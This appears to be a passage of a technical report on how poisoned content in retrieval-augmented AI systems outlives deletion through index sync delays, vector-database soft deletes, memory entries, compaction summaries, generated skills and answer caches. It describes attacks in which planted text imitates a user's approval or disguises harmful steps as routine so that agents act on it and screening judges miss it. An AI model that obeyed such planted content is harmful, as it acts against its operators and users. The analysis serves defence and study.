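Deleting the report therefore does little to help Eve mislead more colleagues, and she would reach the most by leaving it where it is. But deletion helps her conceal it, since anyone who follows the link afterwards finds an error page.

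### What providers document about deletions

These times may not apply to other products or to today's Copilot. Microsoft's documentation from 2025 and 2026 gives update intervals for several products, but it often covers new and edited text in more detail than deletions.

| Product and route | New or edited text | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, shared SharePoint files | New files daily, edits "immediately" | No time given |
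| Copilot Studio, copied files and articles | Every four to six hours | The same refresh |
| Copilot Studio, direct SharePoint search | "Real time", once SharePoint has indexed the item | No separate time given |
| Copilot connectors | Incremental crawl, as often as every 15 minutes | Next full crawl, daily by default for most connectors |
| Amazon Bedrock | Next sync | Next sync |

The entries for Microsoft 365 Copilot come from Microsoft's page on the semantic index, the part of Copilot's search that uses embeddings, as it stood in May 2026. The policy is older than the ConfusedPilot study. James Bell, a Microsoft employee, described it in almost the same words in an online question session that Sarah_Gilbert (2023) announced. In the 2024 tests, new documents affected answers within minutes, although Microsoft indexed them only once a day. Copilot also searches by keyword, so a new file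 may reach an answer before the semantic index includes it. A deletion would then have to reach both indexes before the document lost its effect. "Immediately" may not mean instantly, since text edited out of a document continued to appear in answers for more than a minute.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, an agent can search SharePoint directly, or the operator can have the files copied into a separate store with its own index. Microsoft refreshes the copies every four to six hours, and the refresh also removes content that is no longer in the source. Operators can't start a refresh by hand, so a false document may stay in the store for hours after they delete it from SharePoint. Microsoft lists the same interval for OneDrive and for articles from Salesforce, Confluence, ServiceNow and Zendesk.

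A live permission check might shorten that wait. For each question, Copilot Studio checks with the source whether the user may see the content, even though the text comes from the copy. If the file is gone from the source, the check could fail and immediately keep the deleted text out of the answer. Microsoft does not describe this case, but an operator could test it by deleting a harmless file and asking about it.

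Deletions can take longer than additions to reach the index of Copilot connectors, which bring outside sources such as wikis and ticket systems into Microsoft 365. An incremental crawl looks only for new and changed items and, Microsoft states, "doesn't handle deletions", so a removed item stays in the index until a full crawl covers the whole source. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, administrators can schedule crawls as often as every 15 minutes or as rarely as every fourth week. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), a product roadmap entry, lists one day as the default interval for full crawls for most connectors.

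Companies that build their own connectors have had to send Microsoft a separate request for each deletion. Microsoft's *Full refresh of custom connectors datasource* (2025) announced a full refresh that would remove deleted items automatically. For a small preview programme covering connectors built by other firms, Microsoft notes that it learns of a deletion only when the connector reports it. Deleted items in that programme should leave Microsoft's systems within 30 days, and Microsoft advises administrators to schedule crawls less than 14 days apart.

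Microsoft's *Improved content freshness using Copilot connectors with webhooks-led notifications* (2025) describes a feature that lets services such as Confluence, Jira and GitHub notify Copilot of changes as they happen. The feature was still in development in July 2026, and Microsoft's description promises more frequent "updates" without mentioning deletions. If the notifications cover only new and edited pages, false text will appear in answers sooner but will take as long as before to disappear after its page is deleted.

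With Amazon Bedrock, the delay depends mainly on how often the operator runs a sync. When operators remove an entire data source from a knowledge base, they can choose "Delete" to remove its embeddings too or "Retain" to keep them in the vector store.

Withdrawing permission to read a document can also be slow to take effect. Microsoft warns that changes to permissions may take up to 24 hours to reach Copilot from a connected source. Knostic, a security company, reports that Copilot used to reveal details of files to people who had just lost access to them, and that Microsoft has since fixed this. SharePoint administrators can hide an item from search results immediately, but Microsoft calls this a "quick fix" because the item reappears unless they also delete it or change its permissions.

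### Slow deletions change the arithmetic

When an index synchronises less often, most of the exposure can come after the deletion. Suppose an index synchronises every six hours and handles additions and deletions in the same run. A document that is online for ten minutes at a random time has a one in 36 chance of being indexed. If it is, it stays in the index for six hours, including at least 350 minutes after its deletion. At six questions an hour, it affects 36 answers.

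Averaged over all the times when the document might appear, the exposure is still ten minutes:

$$\frac{1}{36} \times 360 \text{ minutes} = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

The schedule doesn't change the average number of people misled, but it concentrates the harm in a few cases. Under it, Eve's report would usually mislead nobody and occasionally mislead dozens, whereas in Copilot as the Texas team measured it, the report would often mislead one or two people.

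Separate crawls for additions and deletions raise the average too. Suppose a connector runs an incremental crawl every 15 minutes and a full crawl, which removes deleted pages, once a day. The incremental crawl has a two in three chance of finding a page that is online for ten minutes. If it does, the page stays in the index until the next full crawl, on average 12 hours and about 72 questions later. Running full crawls more often therefore limits the damage, while running incremental crawls more often only makes it more likely that a short-lived page is indexed.

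### A snapshot can preserve an edit after its reversal

These calculations assume that a false document appears at a random moment. An attacker who can predict the schedule doesn't have to rely on chance. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, using Wikipedia as one example. Volunteers there revert most vandalism, often within minutes. But Wikipedia also publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, which AI developers use as training data. A false edit that is on the page when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer reverts it.

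Carlini and colleagues estimated, conservatively in their view, that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the articles in a Wikipedia snapshot in this way. They based this on records of past snapshots and reverts and did not plant any text themselves. The estimate doesn't measure how a model trained on that text would answer.

The same thing can happen to a RAG system whose operator fills its index from a Wikipedia snapshot rather than the live site. The false text may become searchable only after its removal from the source, so $t_2$ comes later than $t_3$ and the whole exposure follows the deletion. Suppose an article contains a false date for ten minutes on the first of the month, and the snapshot records the page during that time. The operator builds the index on the eighth and replaces it a month later. The system can then give the false date for about 30 days, starting a week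 after a volunteer corrected the article.

False text is more likely to affect an answer if it is planted in a RAG system's knowledge base than in training data, where it is one sentence among billions and may have no noticeable effect. A RAG system can insert it into the model's prompt whenever someone asks a related question.

A reader who checks the source will find a working article with the correct date instead of an error page like Bob's, so the answer looks like the model's mistake. But Wikipedia keeps a public history of each article, which normally includes reverted edits, their times and the accounts that made them. An investigator who knows the snapshot's date can look up what the article contained that day.

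Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikipedia could record its articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a particular page will be recorded. It could also hold a snapshot back for a while and remove edits that volunteers revert before its release. A RAG operator can apply the second idea independently by comparing the snapshot with the current articles before building the index and leaving out any text that editors have since reverted.

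## Does a vector database erase what it deletes?

A vector database usually doesn't erase deleted content straight away. When a deletion reaches the index, many databases only mark the chunk as deleted. Searches stop returning it, but its embedding stays in storage until a later clean-up. After a temporary poisoning, these leftover embeddings may help an investigator recover what the attacker planted. They could in principle also keep influencing which documents the system retrieves, although the evidence for that is weak.

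### How an HNSW index finds a chunk

Comparing a question with every chunk gives an exact result, but the search time grows in proportion to the size of the collection. Most vector databases therefore use an approximate method, most commonly the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), which Malkov and Yashunin introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (2016). Each chunk is a node linked to a few nodes with similar embeddings, and a search follows these links. The bottom layer of the graph contains every node, and each higher layer contains a small random sample, so links there span longer distances.

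The index draws the highest layer $l$ of a new chunk at random:

$$l = \lfloor -\ln(U) \cdot m_L \rfloor, \qquad m_L = \frac{1}{\ln M}$$

$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $M$ is the number of links a new node makes in each layer. A node reaches layer $j$ or higher with probability $M^{-j}$. With $M = 16$ and a million chunks, about 62,500 reach layer 1, 3,900 reach layer 2 and 15 reach layer 4.

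Insertion then works as follows:

1. Starting from a fixed entry point in the top layer, the algorithm moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the new embedding, until no neighbour is closer than the current node.
2. It drops one layer and continues from the same node, and repeats this until it reaches the new chunk's highest layer.
3. From there down, it collects a longer list of nearby nodes in each layer and links the new chunk with $M$ of them, in both directions.
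4. If one of those neighbours now has too many links, the algorithm trims that neighbour's list.

The algorithm links a new node to a candidate only if the candidate is closer to the new node than to any neighbour already chosen. Without this rule, the nodes in a tight cluster might link only to one another, and a search could get stuck there.

The search for a question descends to the bottom layer in the same way. There it keeps a list of the closest nodes found so far and repeatedly checks the neighbours of the nearest unexplored node. It stops when no remaining candidate could improve the list. The text of the closest $k$ nodes goes into the model's prompt. In Malkov and Yashunin's tests on low-dimensional data, the search work grew no faster than the logarithm of the collection's size.

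### Why databases mark a chunk instead of removing it

The trimming in step 4 makes removal difficult because node A may still link to node B after B's link to A is gone. Each node stores only its outgoing links, so B has no list of the nodes that point to it. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that to find them all, a database must either scan every list in the index or maintain a second set of reverse links, which doubles the link data and adds work to every update.

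Removing B without repairing the graph also breaks every route through B. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) compared several ways of removing 80% of the points from HNSW indexes in small steps, and accuracy fell fastest when nothing replaced the broken routes.

Repairing the index after a deletion takes time. On a dataset of 10 million vectors, Wu and colleagues measured 0.022 milliseconds for an insertion into an HNSW index and 0.048 for a deletion with an existing repair method. With two methods for a related kind of graph, a deletion took 3 and 14 times as long as an insertion. In another test, the HNSW repair method found on average only 42% of the nodes that pointed to a deleted one. Wu and colleagues' own method gives every link a version number. Raising the deleted node's version invalidates all old links to it at once, without having to find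 them, and a deletion then takes about as long as an insertion.

A shop with a small wiki would never notice these fractions of a millisecond, but it may well use the same software as companies that update millions of records. In *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025) found that marking was the fastest way to delete, since it only requires setting a flag, but that accuracy fell as updates accumulated, until a rebuild restored it. In one test, they replaced 100,000 of 500,000 vectors at a time and had to rebuild the index after every round of marking to keep the true nearest neighbour among the top ten results for 84% of queries. The operator of a wiki that loses a few pages a week has no such reason to rebuild, so a marked chunk could stay in storage for a long time.

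Searches also still pass through marked nodes. Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, tested Faiss, an open-source search library, with 114,516 embeddings, 70% of them marked as deleted. Faiss made exactly as many distance calculations with its deletion filter as without it, and all 100 queries the researchers replayed involved at least one deleted embedding. No deleted record appeared in the results. In the shop, a question about refunds might still be compared with the deleted notice's embedding, but the model would not receive the notice's text. Culatana and Li note that someone who sees only the search results learns nothing about the deleted records.

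### What an investigator can recover from storage

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 excerpts from Wikipedia articles into ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, and removed 500 of them with its normal delete function. ChromaDB stopped returning the deleted records, but its folder on disk did not shrink. The researchers then read the index file directly and recovered all 500 deleted embeddings, each with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original.

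Direct proof exists for only one product, and their evidence for two other systems is weaker. The HNSW index in Faiss has no working delete function, so the 500 vectors they recovered from it had never been deleted. They could not read the files of Weaviate, another vector database, and inferred that the data was still there because the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. That growth is little evidence of what a later clean-up would remove.

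Recovery also requires access to the raw storage files or a backup of them. An administrator or hosting provider may have this access, but customers and employees who can only ask the system questions do not. A company that rents its vector database as a cloud service would need the provider's help.

To turn the recovered embeddings back into text, the researchers used Vec2Text, which guesses a text and corrects the guess until its embedding comes close to the recovered one. The reconstructed texts averaged 0.207 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which a perfect copy scores 1. From 98 biographies of living people, the program recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. From 1,000 invented medical records, it recovered half of the surnames but no dates of birth or record numbers. With the shop's deleted notice, it might reveal that the text was about refunds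 but fail to recover the number of days.

The score also depends on the embedding model, and it fell to 0.020 with embeddings from OpenAI. Chakraborttii and colleagues nevertheless claim that an attacker does not need to know which model the victim used. To test this, they took texts that Vec2Text had already reconstructed and used three other models to measure how similar those texts were to the originals. They did not reconstruct any text from those models' embeddings, so the test does not support the claim.

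An investigator has an easier task than a thief because the investigator can start from a suspicion. If a customer kept a copy of the false answer, the investigator can embed it with the company's model and look for a deleted embedding close to it. A match would suggest that the index once contained a chunk on this subject. It would not identify the author, and it might not even show what the chunk claimed, since versions of a policy with different periods have almost the same embedding.

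The original wording may also survive. ChromaDB keeps metadata in SQLite, a common database format, and Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that SQLite leaves deleted data readable in the file until something overwrites it. They were concerned with encryption keys, but the same should apply to a chunk's text if it is stored in such a file. They did not try to recover text this way.

The chance to recover deleted records ends with a rebuild or with compaction, a clean-up job that rewrites the files without the records marked as deleted. Backups can preserve the old files for months longer. Rebuilding a poisoned index immediately, the obvious response, can therefore destroy evidence unless someone copies the files first. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a privacy measure that can also destroy evidence, because it encrypts deleted embeddings and destroys the key. It reduced the reconstruction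 score to zero, and it would prevent investigators as well as thieves from reconstructing the deleted content.

### Does a deleted record still influence searches?

Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, a paper from the same college and with one author in common, argue that it does. They first checked that deleted records no longer appear in query results. For each of 18 target records, they composed a query that returned the target first, deleted the target, waited a few seconds if the service needed time to update, and ran the query again. They did this with five vector databases and search libraries and three random seeds. In all 270 trials, the target was missing from the top 40 results. The delays of hours or days described in the previous section occur before the deletion reaches the index.

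The researchers then looked for a subtler effect in ChromaDB, with 500 invented patient records. They calculated the centroid of the top five results, which is the average of their embeddings, before and after the deletion, and measured how far it had moved:

$$\Delta = \lVert \mu_{\text{pre}} - \mu_{\text{post}} \rVert$$

Deleting the target shifted the centroid by a median of 0.1522. As a control, Mukkuzhi and colleagues deleted a record on a similar subject that was not among the top five, and the median shift was 0.0412. Deleting the target moved the centroid further than deleting the control in 53 of 54 comparisons. The researchers conclude that the target left a lasting imprint on the graph.

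They define a record as erased if searches after its deletion are indistinguishable from searches in an index that never contained it. But they instead compared the results after the deletion with those from before it, when the target still ranked first. Deleting the target removes one of the five results and lets another record in, which moves the centroid under any search method, including one that uses no graph.

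If a record $y$ takes the place of the target $x$, the other results stay the same and all embeddings have length 1, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert x - y \rVert}{k} = \frac{\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(x, y)}}{k}$$

With $k = 5$, a shift of 0.1522 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.71 between the deleted record and its replacement. In the shop example from the opening section, the planted notice, with embedding (5, 12), and the page on delivery times, with embedding (12, 5), happen to have the same similarity (120/169, or 0.71). If the delivery page replaced the notice among five results, the centroid would move by 0.1523. An index that had never contained the notice would return the same five chunks, so none of this shift would come from residue.

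The paper's worked example has the same problem. It replaces the point (0.9, 0.2) with (0.5, 0.6) in a set of three, which produces a shift of about 0.188. The difference between the two points accounts for the entire shift, but the paper attributes it to links that the deleted record left behind.

The control deletes a record from outside the top five, so the comparison mostly shows that an average changes more when one of its members is replaced. The control still produced a shift of 0.0412, and its top five changed in at least half of the trials, although an exact search would have shown no change. Removing a nearby record may have altered the search's route through the graph. If so, the effect was small, equivalent to swapping one result for another with a similarity of 0.98.

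Mukkuzhi and colleagues rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted records and measured the same shift of 0.1522, with the same confidence interval. This is the strongest evidence against a lasting imprint, because an index built only from the surviving records has never contained the target, which is the state their definition requires. They conclude that rebuilding does not work, but it is more likely that the deletion left nothing for the rebuild to remove and that both indexes returned the same results.

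One of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They propose a repair that saves the neighbours' links when a record is inserted and restores them when it is deleted, and they report that it reduced the shift to 0.0012. If another record had taken the target's place, it would have to be practically a copy of the target, with a similarity of about 0.99998. Perhaps the repaired index still returned the target, or perhaps the researchers measured this shift from a different starting point, such as an index that never contained the target. In the second case, the result would be evidence that the repair works, but it would not be comparable with 0.1522. The paper's description is too brief to tell which is right.

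They also added 2,500 new records close to a deleted one and found that searches no longer returned the deleted record's old neighbours. They attribute this to damage to the graph, but so many new records on the same subject could push the old ones out of the search results in any index.

*Ghost Vectors* makes the even larger claim that, in a Faiss index of 1,000 records, 95% of the top results differed depending on whether 50 records were only marked as deleted or actually removed. Culatana and Li's results make this doubtful. When they deleted records at random, searches found about 99% of the true nearest neighbours among the remaining records, whether the deleted records were only marked or the index was rebuilt without them. The two sets of results must therefore have been almost identical.

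Deletions can damage a graph, however. When Culatana and Li marked 90% of a collection as deleted, with the deletions concentrated in one region, the share of true neighbours that Faiss found was 42 percentage points lower than with an index whose links had been repaired. This could matter to an operator who marks everything from a large compromised source as deleted. According to *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024), reusing a deleted node's place for a new record can also leave some of the old neighbours without incoming links, so that searches no longer find them. A genuine refund policy could in principle disappear from the results in this way after someone deletes a false one. In both cases the system misses genuine documents, but it does not bring back the false text.

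### A store that equals a fresh build

*Lightfoot* made the comparison that *Ghost Echoes* lacks, but for a graph of entities instead of an HNSW index. *Lightfoot*'s design is intended to pass the opening section's test for complete deletion.

To achieve this, the system makes everything in the store depend only on passages that still exist. A language model extracts names and facts from each passage separately. The system treats two names of the same type as one entity if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.92, and links entities as synonyms if the similarity is at least 0.80, with no limit on the number of links. It never merges descriptions from several passages into one text. When someone deletes a passage, the system also deletes the names and facts extracted from it and recalculates the affected groups and links.

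In the main test, the system deleted 1,140 of 11,402 passages in 14 seconds without calling a language model. A separate process then built a fresh index from the remaining passages. Every table in the edited index matched the fresh one, including 68,455 entities and 92,608 facts. An earlier version, which limited the number of synonym links, had differed from a fresh build by 12 entities and 340 links.

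HippoRAG 2, a comparable system, also passed the test on this collection, apart from rounding differences. It links each entity to at most 100 neighbours, and no entity in this collection had more than 55. The limit affected the result in a small artificial collection of customer accounts with nearly identical names. After 40 of its 160 passages were deleted, HippoRAG 2 had 7,558 synonym links, compared with 8,123 in a fresh build.

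LightRAG, a third system, uses a language model to merge descriptions from different documents, so deleting a document requires rewriting every description it contributed to. This took 2,187 model calls and 3.7 hours, and *Lightfoot* did not check whether the result matched a fresh build. *Lightfoot* reviewed 17 open-source systems of this kind. Only five could delete a single document, and none had documented or tested that deletion was equivalent to never having added the document.

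The match covers only the contents of the tables, so the database's files may still hold readable remains of the deleted rows, as ChromaDB's did. *Lightfoot*'s default deletion also removes the query-log lines that cite the deleted passages. That makes sense when a person asks a company to erase their data, but after a poisoning it would delete the record of which questions had retrieved the planted document.

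## What can carry the false claim on after its source is gone?

An index sync or a rebuild removes the planted document's chunks, but the false claim may also be in text that the system wrote while the document was there. Such a derived copy has its own place in storage, so removing the document leaves it unchanged. In ConfusedPilot, a colleague made a copy by hand when he saved Copilot's answer in his own document. Assistants with a memory, a skill library or an answer cache make copies automatically. Suppose the planted chunk leaves the index at time $s_0$ and the $n$ derived copies drop out of use at times $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Answers then stop using the claim at

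$$t_4 = \max(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

so a single overlooked copy can extend the exposure by months. Most research on these copies dates from 2026, and it mainly tests planted instructions and secrets, so its bearing on false facts is partly a matter of inference.

### How "the notice claims" becomes a fact

While the false notice is in the shop's index, a customer asks whether she can return a jacket she bought 60 days ago. The assistant replies that, according to the returns notice, she has 90 days. Depending on its design, the system may then store several new texts.

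| Derived copy | What the system might store | When the system uses it again |
|---|---|---|
| Session summary | "Told the customer that she has 90 days to return the jacket" | When the conversation continues |
| Memory entry | "Customers have 90 days to return items" | When anyone asks about returns |
| Skill | "To handle a return, check that the purchase is less than 90 days old, then approve it" | When the assistant processes a return |
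| Cached answer | "According to the returns notice, you have 90 days" | When a customer asks a similar question |

The summary and the memory entry each shorten the previous text without changing the return period. The answer attributes the period to the notice, the summary records only what the assistant told the customer, and the memory entry states the period as a fact. The assistant doesn't need the attribution to answer the next customer, but without it nothing connects the memory entry to the deleted page.

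*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents lose a source in this way. Each test has two tasks. In the first, an agent reads outside text, such as a web page or an email, and a language model condenses it into a memory entry. In the second, the agent retrieves the entry and may act on it, for instance by sending an email or making a purchase. In one example, a web page recommends resuming a particular workflow, and the memory entry describes it as the user's own.

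An entry counts as laundered if it presents outside content as the user's history, workflow or confirmation. Six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters wrote entries for 96 attack cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Depending on the model, 95.8% to 100% of the entries were laundered. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the rate was 99.0%, but the agent carried out the harmful action in only 8.3% of cases. A test of the agent's next action would therefore have missed most of the laundered entries.

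These rates come from a prompt for helpful memories that included no instruction to track sources. Xu and colleagues also tried a prompt that produced readable notes about each source, but the notes alone did not stop the agent from acting on the entries. On 30 invented attack cases with the same Qwen model, the agent carried out the harmful action 29 times with the notes and 26 times without them.

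Their defence keeps the source in separate fields that the model cannot edit. If a claim $q$ in memory $m$ rests on the observations $o_i$, its authority may not exceed that of the least trusted one:

$$\text{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min_i\, \text{auth}(o_i)$$

Before each action, a program checks whether this authority is high enough for the action's risk. With correct labels, no unauthorised high-risk action got through in the tests. When the researchers forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded.

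This protection against a false claim is narrow, because the rules let an agent read and repeat text from outside sources and require a user's confirmation only for actions with consequences. The shop's assistant could still tell every customer that returns are accepted for 90 days, but it could not pay out a refund based on that memory alone. A page on the company's own wiki might also start with a more trusted label than a web page.

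### Summaries that replace the conversation

Coding agents lose sources in a similar way during a single long session. When the conversation no longer fits into the model's context, the agent summarises it, discards the original and continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined this step in nine open-source coding agents. Five first turn the conversation into one plain text in which only written labels show who said what, while the other four keep the speaker of each message in a separate field.

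Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval, formatted to look like a message from the user, in material that the agent reads. Each agent's compaction code and prompt then ran 15 times in total across three models. The summary recorded the approval as the user's own instruction in 13 to 15 of the runs for each of the five agents that use plain text, and in none of the runs for the other four.

An ordinary false document doesn't imitate a user's message. When Dabirsiaghi planted the same content without the imitation, one of the plain-text agents attributed it to the user in 6% of runs, compared with 87% with the imitation. A false refund notice would therefore rarely be mistaken for an instruction from the user, but its content can still get into the summary. Codex, one of the four agents that store the speaker separately, usually kept the planted text and recorded that it came from a document.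 The shop's memory entry lacks that attribution, but the comparison shows that a system's design can preserve it.

Further summarising doesn't remove a planted claim either. Dabirsiaghi compacted 18 conversations five times in a row with the same plain-text agent. The planted text was in 72% of the summaries after both the first and fifth rounds. By the fifth, the agent had long since discarded the document that showed where the text came from.

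The next agent to read such a summary tends to follow it. In another test, the planted text told the agent to leave alone a file that the task required it to edit. Agents that received only the summary avoided the file in 92% of 48 runs, compared with 98% when a real user had given the instruction and 6% when nobody had.

Since the software usually still holds the user's real messages, a program can check the summary against them. Dabirsiaghi tested a check that relabels any claim the summary attributes to the user if the claim resembles the outside text more than anything the user wrote. The check caught 77% of the false attributions and relabelled 2% of the legitimate content by mistake. It would not help with the return period, because the summary presents that as a fact about the shop and doesn't attribute it to the user.

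### Deleting the original but keeping the summary

None of these tests included a deletion. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what remains when an assistant deletes the original record but keeps its summaries. They took 50 chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory, and inserted three random codes into each, presented as private information about the user. One version of the assistant stored the user's messages unchanged, and another stored a summary of key facts. After the deletion, the researchers tried to recover the codes by asking for them directly, asking what the assistant remembered about the user, and issuing a fake debugging command.

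They compared five ways of handling a request to forget. The last column gives the share of codes they could still recover from the version with key-fact summaries, using Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

| Deletion mode | Original record | Summary | Codes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Stays | Stays | 21% |
| Original only | Code removed | Stays | 21% |
| New summary | Code removed | Written again from the cleaned record | 0% |
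| Full purge | Code removed | Code removed | 0% |
| Redaction | Marker in place of the code | Marker in place of the code | 0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, deleting only the original left 22% of the codes recoverable, while all three modes that also changed the summary left none recoverable.

Deleting the original removed nothing from the summaries. About 20% of the codes were recoverable afterwards, compared with 21% before. The share was low from the start because most codes had never made it into a summary. Deletion worked only in the version without summaries, where the recoverable share fell from 79% to zero.

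The zeros are less informative than they look. Two of the successful modes search for the exact code and remove it from both places, and the third writes the summary again from a record that no longer contains it. A model has almost no chance of guessing a code from about 5.6 billion possibilities, so any other result would have pointed to a fault in the software. Chen and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0% to 0%, but their method resamples the observed results and can't produce anything else when all of them are zero. With 50 independent histories and no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%:

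$$1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

A false claim probably survives summarising more often than a random code does. In a separate test on ordinary facts about users, Gemma's recall of facts that can be paraphrased was 44% from the original messages and 43% from the shortest summaries, while its recall of exact strings fell from 40% to 32%. The share of false claims left in summaries could therefore be well above 20%.

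A false claim is also harder to find once a summary has reworded it. A search for "90 days" misses a summary that says "three months", and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that matching exact text cannot detect a paraphrased fact. Rewriting the summary from the remaining records avoids this problem, because nobody has to find the claim in the summary. But the system must know which summaries drew on the deleted record, and it must still have the other records they drew on. A coding agent that discards the conversation after compacting it into a summary cannot do this.

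### When a record becomes a skill

Some agents turn records of their past work into skills, which are stored procedures with a name, a description and often some code. For each new task, the agent searches its skill library and selects the skills that seem relevant. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect of a harmful record would survive this conversion and continue after the record was deleted.

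The Tencent team prepared 150 records. Of these, 65 describe a harmful step as routine work, for example sending data outside the company as a backup. Another 65 describe the same kinds of steps in openly malicious words, and 20 are harmless. Two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, converted the records into skills.

A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the 65 disguised records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that SkillX made from them. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because SkillX makes about four skills from each record and the harmful step may not be in all of them. If only one skill in four contained it, a perfect judge would flag 25% of the skills.

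Anything2Skill allows a fairer comparison because it made 30 skills from 27 of the disguised records, or about one each. In that comparison, detection fell from 100% to 44.4%. Converting records into skills seems to make harmful content harder to recognise, but the fall from 98.5% to 11.4% probably exaggerates the effect.

This is partly because the system gives each skill a harmless-sounding name and description. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 11 when given only their content and 3 when also given their names and documentation. An operator who screens new documents but not the skills made from them may therefore miss material that the same screen would have caught earlier.

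To test deletion, Ying and colleagues ran the same 25 tasks under three conditions.

| What the agent had | Tasks in which the attack counted as successful |
|---|---|
| The harmful record in its context | 17 of 25 |
| Skills made from such records | 10 of 25 |
| The same skills, after deletion of the records | 8 of 25 |

The paper's figure of 80.0% persistence after deletion is eight successes divided by ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 94%. This range matters less than usual because the deletion did not touch the skill library, so the true persistence may well be 100%. A language model chose the skills for each task, and its choices can vary from run to run, which could explain the two missing successes.

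An attack counted as successful if the agent selected a skill that the judge or a list of suspicious patterns identified as a violation, whether or not the agent did any harm. The same detectors thus measured both concealment and success, so a harmful skill that escaped them completely could not count as a success. In a small additional check, the agent's code contained a dangerous command in three of four poisoned tasks and in neither of two clean ones, but the researchers did not run the code against live services.

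A single model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, made, selected and judged the skills. In a larger SkillX test, 56.2% of the 32 attack tasks counted as successful, but 305 of the 356 skills in the library came from poisoned records. A company with one planted document among thousands would have a much smaller share of such skills in its library.

Ying and colleagues tested harmful procedures, but a false return period could get into a skill in the same way, as a condition in an otherwise sensible routine for approving returns. A judge that searches for malicious steps would be even less likely to flag it, because nothing in the skill would look dangerous. After the notice was deleted, the assistant would continue to approve late returns, and a customer might never see an answer that mentions 90 days.

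### Copies of copies

An agent that uses a false memory may write the claim down again. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted text through this process in five open-source memory systems. They built 155 sequences of tasks, such as handling emails, bookings and payments, and planted an instruction in something the agent read during one of the tasks. The memory system updated itself after each task. The results below come from the 93 sequences that each stayed within one field of work, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model.

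The researchers distinguished two ways the planted text can return. In persistence, the agent retrieves an entry written during the task in which it first read the text. In propagation, it retrieves an entry that the system wrote or changed later. The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieved any planted text. The last two columns show how many of those retrievals included a propagated entry, for ordinary planted text and for text that a program had optimised for each memory system.

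| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved ordinary planted text | Of these, with a later copy | With a later copy, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 40% | 63% |
| Memora | 86% | 38% | 52% |
| Letta | 65% | 23% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 22% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 18% | 37% |

If an operator deleted only the original entries after such a sequence, the later copies would remain. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and the table can't show how strongly the copies would influence answers on their own. With ordinary planted text, the agent retrieved later copies without the original in only 1% to 8% of cases. Removing the original might reduce the effect, or the copies might take its place in the search results.

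The agent did not always act on what it retrieved, and followed ordinary planted text in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. The effect was weaker when the researchers filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations beforehand and mixed tasks from different fields. The agent then followed even optimised text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never did with Letta.

A false fact may spread more easily than these instructions did. MemoryDojo saves the agent's final response after each task but leaves out the memories the agent retrieved, to keep old entries from being copied again automatically. An instruction therefore spreads only if the agent follows or mentions it. A false fact such as a wrong return period would be in the response every time a customer asked about returns, so each ordinary answer could produce another copy.

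A successful clean-up is much harder to prove than a successful attack. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that one working path is enough to demonstrate an attack, while evidence of recovery has to cover every place where the stored material could take effect again. Their survey of 683 papers found little evidence on repairing derived copies, or on whether a repaired system stays clean once it starts learning again.

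### Cached answers

A semantic cache saves money by reusing an answer when someone asks a similar question. It works with any chatbot, including one that uses RAG. According to Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, open-source software and major cloud services, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, offer such caches. An entry contains an earlier question $k$, its embedding $E(k)$ and the answer. When a new question $q$ arrives, the cache returns the stored answer if

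$$\cos(E(k), E(q)) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, and the cache stores it with the new question.

Suppose the shop sets $\tau = 0.95$. While the false notice is in the index, a customer asks how long she has to return an item, and the cache stores the answer "90 days" with the question's embedding, (3, 4). The next day, after the notice is gone from the index, another customer asks about the deadline for returning sale items. If that question has the embedding (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so the customer gets the stored answer, even though sale items may always have had a different deadline. A question about delivery times with the embedding (12, 5) has a similarity of only 0.86, so the system answers it from the current documents.

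A lower threshold saves more money but returns each stored answer, true or false, for more questions. The model also cannot correct a stored answer, because the cache sends it straight to the user. When a planted passage is in the index, the model at least receives it alongside the genuine ones.

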